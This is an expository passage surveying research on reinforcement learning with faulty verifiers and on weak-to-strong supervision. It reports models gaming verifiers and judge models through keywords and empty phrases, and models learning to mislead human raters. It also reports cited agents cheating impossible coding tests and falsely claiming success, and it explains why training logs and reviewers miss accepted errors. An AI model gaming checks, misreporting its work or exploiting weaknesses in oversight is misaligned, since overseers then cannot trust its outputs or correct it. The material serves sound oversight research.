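These errors were all random, so the model could not cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers can be checked perfectly, and built specific faults into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in one attempt.

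| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing keyword A | 64.3 | 54.3 |
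| Accepts anything containing keyword B | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. Systematic false positives did much more. When the verifier accepted near misses, nearly every answer from both models was soon one it would accept. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so accuracy stopped improving.

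The two keywords had such different effects because each came with a different way of working. Answers with keyword A still contained mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off at a moderate value. With keyword B, the model switched to working that ended in an arbitrary number. If ordinary working were right 20% of the time and this style almost never, the verifier would accept 20% of ordinary answers and all answers in the new style. Switching styles would then raise the reward fivefold while accuracy fell to almost zero.

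J doesn't predict this collapse. A verifier that accepts any answer containing the keyword but is otherwise perfect never rejects a correct answer, so its FNR is zero and J = 1 − FPR can't be negative. The theory then allows slow learning or drift, but not collapse. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, which is false when wrong answers with the keyword are always accepted. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right number instead of both. This halves the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so the initial J is higher, but the models ended up less accurate.

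J can also underestimate how much a model will learn. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, its initial FNR was close to 100% and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers whose language the identification program got wrong, and both models then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues propose a different measure, the *conditional advantage* of a pattern, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would have under a perfect verifier. They trained a model about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted answers containing a different three-word phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Rare phrases with a negative value became even rarer and did no harm, because the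 rewards for correct answers did not reinforce them. Computing the measure requires correct labels for a sample of answers and knowledge of which pattern to look for.

Tom Everitt and co-authors published a general theory of corrupted rewards in 2017. Gupta and Joshi cite its result that a few corrupted states can leave an agent with nearly the worst possible regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. An agent that searches for reward will find these states and stay in them, so their rarity offers little protection.

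### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers both *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* and a study by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang that calls noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error each study tested. The optimistic results come from random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

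*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* finds that a label influences training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the answer key lists 417. No attempt will match, so every attempt earns zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If the key instead lists 14, a mistake the model often makes, training reinforces the mistake.

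Real false positives can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the tests that come with a standard set of programming tasks and accept some faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. The accepted errors did not become more common over 800 training steps.

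Judge models are easier to exploit. In one experiment the survey describes, 94% of a model's outputs became the same phrase with no content, which the judge approved. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The other five did not, so chance partly determines whether a model finds a weakness.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss these weaknesses. One judge that worked without reference answers had an FPR of 32% on answers from a weak model and 83% on answers from a strong one. This comparison did not involve training, and nobody has yet measured how much a verifier's FPR typically changes during reinforcement learning. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

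### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known and random, a developer can correct the rewards in the same way as a loss. The *backward correction* replaces the reward *r* with

(*r* − FPR)/J.

A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. For the two-button rater, acceptance gives a reward of 1.17 and rejection −0.5. GRPO would cancel this correction, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or rescaling. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after this normalization. Egashira and colleagues point out that if the error rates are the same for every question, the correction has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

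*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives this correction and a *forward correction* that needs only the FNR. The forward correction can give each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 10%, a correct answer has an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A wrong answer has an average weight of −J, whatever the FPR, so training pushes the model in the right direction. A developer can estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers.

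According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the flip rates before correcting for them. It gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models as verifiers. The forward correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true noise rates.

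Nobody has tested either correction against errors that a model can exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. Both use only the verdict, so if a verifier accepts a correct answer and an answer with an invented citation, any correction of this kind gives them the same reward. Outdated error rates worsen the problem. Once the verifier accepts every wrong answer, J is zero and the backward correction divides by zero.

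Occasional access to a reliable verifier helps. Egashira and colleagues found that when training would otherwise have plateaued, using the verifier at one in every ten steps was enough to make improvement only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it at one in every two. The models usually kept using the keyword but learned to combine it with correct working.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

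Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study when accepted errors spread. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let *a* be the share of all answers that it accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct answer then change at the rate

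*a*(1 − *a*) · [ (*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² ].

The second term in the brackets is never negative. It grows with *q* because accepted errors contribute more to each update as they become more common, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation. The first term describes a side effect of learning. For example, if correct answers tend to cite sources and rejected ones don't, training teaches the model to add citations. If inventing citations is easier than finding them, this also favours answers with invented citations over correct ones.

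Accuracy can fall while the reward rises, so a developer who watches only the reward can miss the decline. For example, if *a* grows from 60% to 70% and *q* from 30% to 45%, the share of correct answers drops from 42% to 38.5%.

Moya and colleagues prove that a more complete training log doesn't help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, verifier and model, where every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, which are identical, so every answer, reward and parameter update has the same probability in both worlds. No monitor can therefore distinguish the worlds from the log alone, and no adjustment based on the log can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer.

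The proof doesn't rule out noticing an invented citation by reading the answers, because the reader is using knowledge from outside the record. Moya and colleagues call such a check an *audit* when it establishes whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method finds the change to the model that makes the audited errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate. If the audits cover every kind of accepted error, any probability those errors lose goes to correct answers.

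One test of the method used a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong in the earlier ones. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. This is an easy case because there is a single, obvious shortcut, which any sample of accepted answers will contain. Rare or varied errors would take more audits to catch, and the method assumes that the auditor is always right.

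### Raters who approve convincing mistakes

People's verdicts can fail in the same way. In the 2024 study of models that learned to mislead people, the raters' FPR on question answering rose by 24 points after the model was trained on human approval. Unless the raters also rejected fewer correct answers, their J fell by 0.24. The developers had not asked for deception, but they rewarded approval, and raters can approve a wrong answer that looks correct.

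Later work found a similar pattern with judge models. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were harder to exploit in the obvious ways. But the models trained on their verdicts produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Adding a second judge therefore helps little if the same kind of answer fools both.

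*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to AI agents that carry out safety research. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging from laboratory tests how a more capable model will behave once people use it. Training an agent on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they miss. This can happen even if the agent has no hidden aim.

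Suppose 100 of 1,000 research reports contain a mistake, and reviewers catch 90 of these mistakes and miss 10. Training then removes all but one of the mistakes they can catch. The reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 9%, although they are as careful as before. The approved reports are no less reliable, because about 1% of them are wrong both before and after training. This concentration of mistakes among those that reviewers miss becomes dangerous if training also *increases* the number they miss, as it did in the question-answering study, or if people trust the approved reports more because reviewers find so little wrong with them.

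Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents may make mistakes unlike any that human researchers make, or use arguments that nobody can follow. Agents that share training data and parameters may make the same mistakes, so a hundred supporting results could provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the decisive test may be the release of a dangerous system, when it is too late to correct them.

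Bowkis and colleagues give suggestive evidence from existing models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that agents will make more errors that reviewers can't catch, but this is hard to test because nobody notices those errors.

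The argument applies less to work that someone can check independently, such as a formal proof or a program with thorough tests. There, a developer can audit a sample of accepted answers and correct the training. For fuzzy tasks, an auditor may be fooled by the same answers that fooled the original reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues see two options. Developers could break fuzzy tasks into parts that people can judge, or they could train agents on tasks that people can supervise and hope that what the agents learn carries over to the fuzzy ones.

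## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

A model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from, even if nobody knows the mixing matrix. This can happen when the labeller's mistakes are hard for the model to copy. For example, a rater may overlook invented citations, and a learner that can't detect those citations will find the resulting errors hard to copy. When the model is more capable than the labeller, researchers call the labeller a *weak supervisor*, the model a *strong student*, and the student's improvement on its supervisor *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

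### The 2023 experiments

The term comes from a team at OpenAI that wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the person:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
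3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0, as EleutherAI, a research group that ran follow-up experiments, points out.

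The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | often above 50% for the largest students | a loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models were closer in size | training a chain of models of increasing size |
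| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the answers |

The confidence loss rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

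The last row matters most for oversight, because developers use that task to build reward models. Training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues don't know why the results on this task were so much worse than on the language datasets.

Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy on the preference task rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. No example had repeated yet, so the student can't have been memorizing repeated examples and was learning the mistakes as a pattern. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

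How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on how easily it can copy the supervisor's errors, as well as on how many there are. In one test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their labels exactly. The student was barely more accurate than those labels. When the researchers replaced them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

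### Neighbouring examples

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) work out when a student can't fit its supervisor's mistakes without making others. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and leaves all other reviews unlabeled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule by using just those two words, but it then has no basis for classifying the unlabeled reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning can't easily isolate the two words, so it learns something closer to the tone of the review.

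The theory gives each example a set of *neighbours*, such as its paraphrases, and assumes that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. Consider the labelled examples of one true class. Let α be the share that the supervisor labelled wrongly, and let *b* be the share of those mistakes that the student corrects. With two classes,

student's error = disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 2*b*),

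because a corrected mistake counts as a disagreement but not as an error, and a copied mistake counts as an error but not as a disagreement.

The *expansion* condition puts a floor under *b*. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples on which some available student would be right and consistent, and let *s* be its share of all the correctly labelled ones. The condition requires the group's neighbours to include more than a share *cs* of the wrongly labelled examples. A student that treats neighbours alike is right on those too, so *b* is at least *cs*. If the student also agrees with the supervisor often enough to guarantee that *s* is at least ¾, then

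student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3*c*/2).

Students that are inconsistent on some examples incur a further term of 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of those examples.

Suppose a rater passes 20% of flawed answers, always because invented citations mislead the rater, and the neighbours of an answer are rewrites that keep its factual errors but may drop its citations. If *c* is 0.9 and a consistent student is right on 95% of the flawed answers that the rater flagged, it is right on at least 85.5% of those the rater passed. Its error on flawed answers is then at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 14.5% = 6.9%, compared with the rater's 20%. Someone without clean labels would see only that the student disagrees with the rater on about 21% of these answers. The bound guarantees an error of at most 14% from that figure.

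A similar argument covers examples that the supervisor left blank. It requires groups of blank examples to have their proper share of neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. From the position of the blank examples, the supervisor's mistakes then look random. With *c* = 1 and a fully consistent student, the bound on its error is

(disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α),

the same formula that recovers a true error rate from randomly flipped labels. A student that disagrees with this rater on 23% of the labelled flawed answers would be wrong on at most 5% of the blank ones.

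Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the film reviews, using a language model to write the paraphrases. The table gives the student's worst result in five training runs.

| Reviews | Rule's error | Measured *c* | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error on blank reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

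The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where *c* was lower, it did no better than the rule, and the bound did not guarantee that it would. Two classes of one dataset are limited evidence, and the method of measuring *c* can miss the worst case. Even so, the student did far better than guessing on reviews for which it had no labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the gain to *overlap* examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can recognise and a harder one that only the student can. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the harder pattern from them.

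None of this contradicts the finding that records alone can't expose systematic errors. The extra information comes from the assumptions about neighbours.

### Gain equals disagreement

The other main theory applies to supervisors who give numerical scores. Suppose answers are either sound or flawed and either long or short, all four combinations are equally common, and length influences the supervisor's scores. The student can tell sound answers from flawed ones but can't detect length, so the best it can do is learn the supervisor's average score for sound answers and for flawed ones.

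| Answer | True score | Supervisor's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, long | 8 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Sound, short | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Flawed, long | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Flawed, short | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |

The supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 9 + 4)/4 = 4.5, and the student's is 0.25. The mean squared difference between their scores, the *misfit*, is 4.25, which is exactly the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

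student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

under four assumptions:

- The loss is the squared difference.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also available.
- One of these functions is the truth.
- The student finds the function closest to the supervisor's scores, with unlimited data.

In the proof, the student is the point in a convex set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the set. The angle at the student, between the lines to the supervisor and to the truth, is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

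Disagreeing with the supervisor does not by itself make a student more accurate. A student that gave random scores would have a large misfit and error. If the student in the example could also detect length, it would fit all four of the supervisor's scores perfectly, so its misfit would be 0 and its error would be 4.5.

When the last two assumptions hold only approximately, the bound gains a remainder with two parts. One part grows with the square root of ε, where ε is the squared error of the best function available to the student. The other shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so reducing it tenfold requires ten thousand times as many labels.

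In tests on the properties of molecules, the gain still tracked the misfit closely. Charikar and colleagues suggest using this to compare students trained by different supervisors and choose the one with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and the misfit. On one dataset with eight supervisors, this picked the best student. But the rule requires enough clean labels to measure each supervisor's error.

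Most classifiers don't meet the convexity assumption. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) remove it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, along with the requirement that the student can represent the truth. They do this by averaging over the randomness of training. Their remainder is proportional to the student's root-mean-square error times its distance from the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. The remainder is zero when the student matches this average, which suggests training on several supervisors' combined labels. In one regression model, they prove that a large enough student matches this average and still has a positive misfit.

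Their analysis also favours confident students, which fits the success of the confidence loss. They recommend adding the *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the label and the prediction in the logarithmic loss. If the supervisor gives two classes 50% each, the ordinary loss pulls the student towards 50%. The reverse loss is log 2 whatever the student predicts, so an undecided supervisor doesn't influence the student through it. Combining the two losses consistently improved the students in their experiments.

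### Does the student need an advantage?

In the score example, the student improves on its supervisor because it has a better representation. Work from 2025 and 2026 describes several other ways to keep a student from copying its supervisor completely.

One mechanism is *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student can compensate when its supervisor was trained with too weak a penalty. They also describe a setting in which the student learns easy features from the supervisor and hard ones from its own broader pretraining.

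Stopping training early can also keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple networks that differ only in width. The student learns the broad pattern in the supervisor's labels quickly and most of the supervisor's mistakes slowly, so at some point it has learned the pattern but few of the mistakes. If training continues, it ends up reproducing the supervisor. On a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. For simple targets, stopping at the best time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit. For more complicated targets, different parts may need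 different stopping times.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its supervisor without having any advantage over it. Their student is the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until it fits its labels exactly, with no penalty. It can do better when the number of labels is intermediate, so that it gets enough signal without also learning too much of the supervisor's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which additional labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the gain, even though the student was much more capable.

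So the student needn't be stronger than its supervisor, but something has to limit how closely it copies the supervisor. That limit is hard to set because only clean labels show where it should be. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap when they used correct labels, rather than the supervisor's, to choose when to stop training.

### Confident mistakes and misread instructions

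A student can be better than its supervisor on average and still fail where the supervisor is least able to notice. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) counted the cases in which the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was uncertain. They call this "deception", though their measure doesn't capture intent and would include honest mistakes. Across four training methods and two datasets of human preferences, the best predictor of such cases was how much the student's confidence varied between examples, which predicted them better than the overall error rate did. A developer could use this variation as a warning sign, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that acting on it makes the confident mistakes rarer.

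One proposed remedy for poor labels is *label refinement*, in which the strong model reads some of the supervisor's examples and then writes new labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method by assuming that the strong model already knows several possible tasks and uses the examples to infer which one is meant. Suppose the supervisor wants the model to flag answers with factual errors, but in 10% of cases the model infers that it should flag answers without sources. Then 10% of the new labels follow the wrong rule, however many the model writes.

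The probabilities of choosing each task, given the intended one, form a mixing matrix over tasks instead of classes. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that removes the error by undoing this mixing, but they doubt it is practical for tasks such as mathematics. In the same framework, training directly on the supervisor's labels also leaves a permanent error, because both the labels and the model's original behaviour are biased. These results depend on the framework, and direct training succeeds under the assumptions in Lang's and Charikar's theories. In a test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no useful reasoning from weaker models' solutions. Refined solutions worked less well than solutions from a capable model.

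### An accurate supervisor may be a bad choice

A company choosing between supervisors should not compare their accuracy alone, because the student's error also depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes it can represent. In the score example, a supervisor who adds 2.12 points to every answer has the same squared error, 4.5, as the one who is swayed by length. But the student can represent a constant bonus, so it inherits the whole 4.5 from the first supervisor and only 0.25 from the second.

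Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove in general that a supervisor's errors affect the student only as filtered by its learning rule. In their smallest example, two supervisors both have a squared error of 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6, so the second student is worse than its supervisor. Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy, as methods in the tradition of Dawid and Skene do, can therefore be the wrong way to combine them for training. A rater with one large error that the student can't represent may be more useful than a rater with a smaller error that the student can represent.

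Unlabelled data can't determine whether training on a supervisor's labels will help, or how to weight two supervisors. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors and the students make the same predictions. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

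A small number of clean labels can settle this, because *m* supervisors leave at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities to estimate, however large the student's representation is. The results cover squared loss and linear learners, for which training on a mixture of labels is equivalent to mixing the students. Fine-tuning a whole language model satisfies neither condition, but it probably still helps to train a student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students, rather than the supervisors, on a small clean sample.

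### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Clean labels can also be used directly for training. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a budget between clean labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. The prices are notional, and only their ratio matters. A 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained first on these and then on the clean ones. The table gives the best results, averaged over three language tasks.

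| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, it is better to buy weak labels, because the money would buy too few good ones to teach the student much. With a large budget, good labels alone are enough. In between, a mixture works best. At $257, the best mixture is about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money roughly in half.

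The budget rules derived from bounds on how much data is needed never lead to such a mixture unless the better source runs out, because they treat every label from a given source as equally valuable. Here, weak labels become less valuable once the student has learned what it can from them, and good labels are then needed to correct their errors.

Mallen and Belrose also tested ways to improve accuracy on the same budget. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 points. Using the good labels on the examples where the student was least certain helped slightly with a $257 budget. The confidence loss that worked so well for GPT-4 didn't help these smaller students.

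More capable students needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, as many as 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but a similar number brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples. If this trend holds for harder tasks, developers should buy fewer and better labels as models improve. But pretraining data already includes material like these exam questions, so a few examples may be enough to specify the task. A few examples are less likely to be enough for a task that no person has done well.

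### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too optimistic about human supervisors. The first is that people's mistakes may be easier to copy. Pretraining on human writing helps a language model predict those mistakes, but does little to help it predict a small model's mistakes. To test the effect of easy imitation, the team added the supervisor's label to every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since real questions don't include a rater's opinion, but it shows that the main results depend on the student imitating its supervisor poorly.

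The other concern is that the students had probably seen people do similar tasks well during pretraining, whereas a model that surpasses people would have no such examples to learn from. One image experiment suggests that a student can still outperform its supervisor without them. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a network that had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a class name. The student reached 64.2%, about two fifths of the way from 56.6% to its ceiling of 74.9%.

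People also differ from small models in which examples they get wrong. A person may label easy cases perfectly and be unable to label hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues imitated this by training models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language datasets, large models trained on easy examples often did well on examples of all difficulties. A model's success on tasks people can supervise is therefore uncertain evidence of how well it will do on tasks they can't.

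A more direct test would use human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues suggest asking eight- or nine-year-olds to label data for a strong model. They leave open what happens when a developer uses a weakly supervised student as a reward model. Another model could learn to exploit the student's remaining mistakes.
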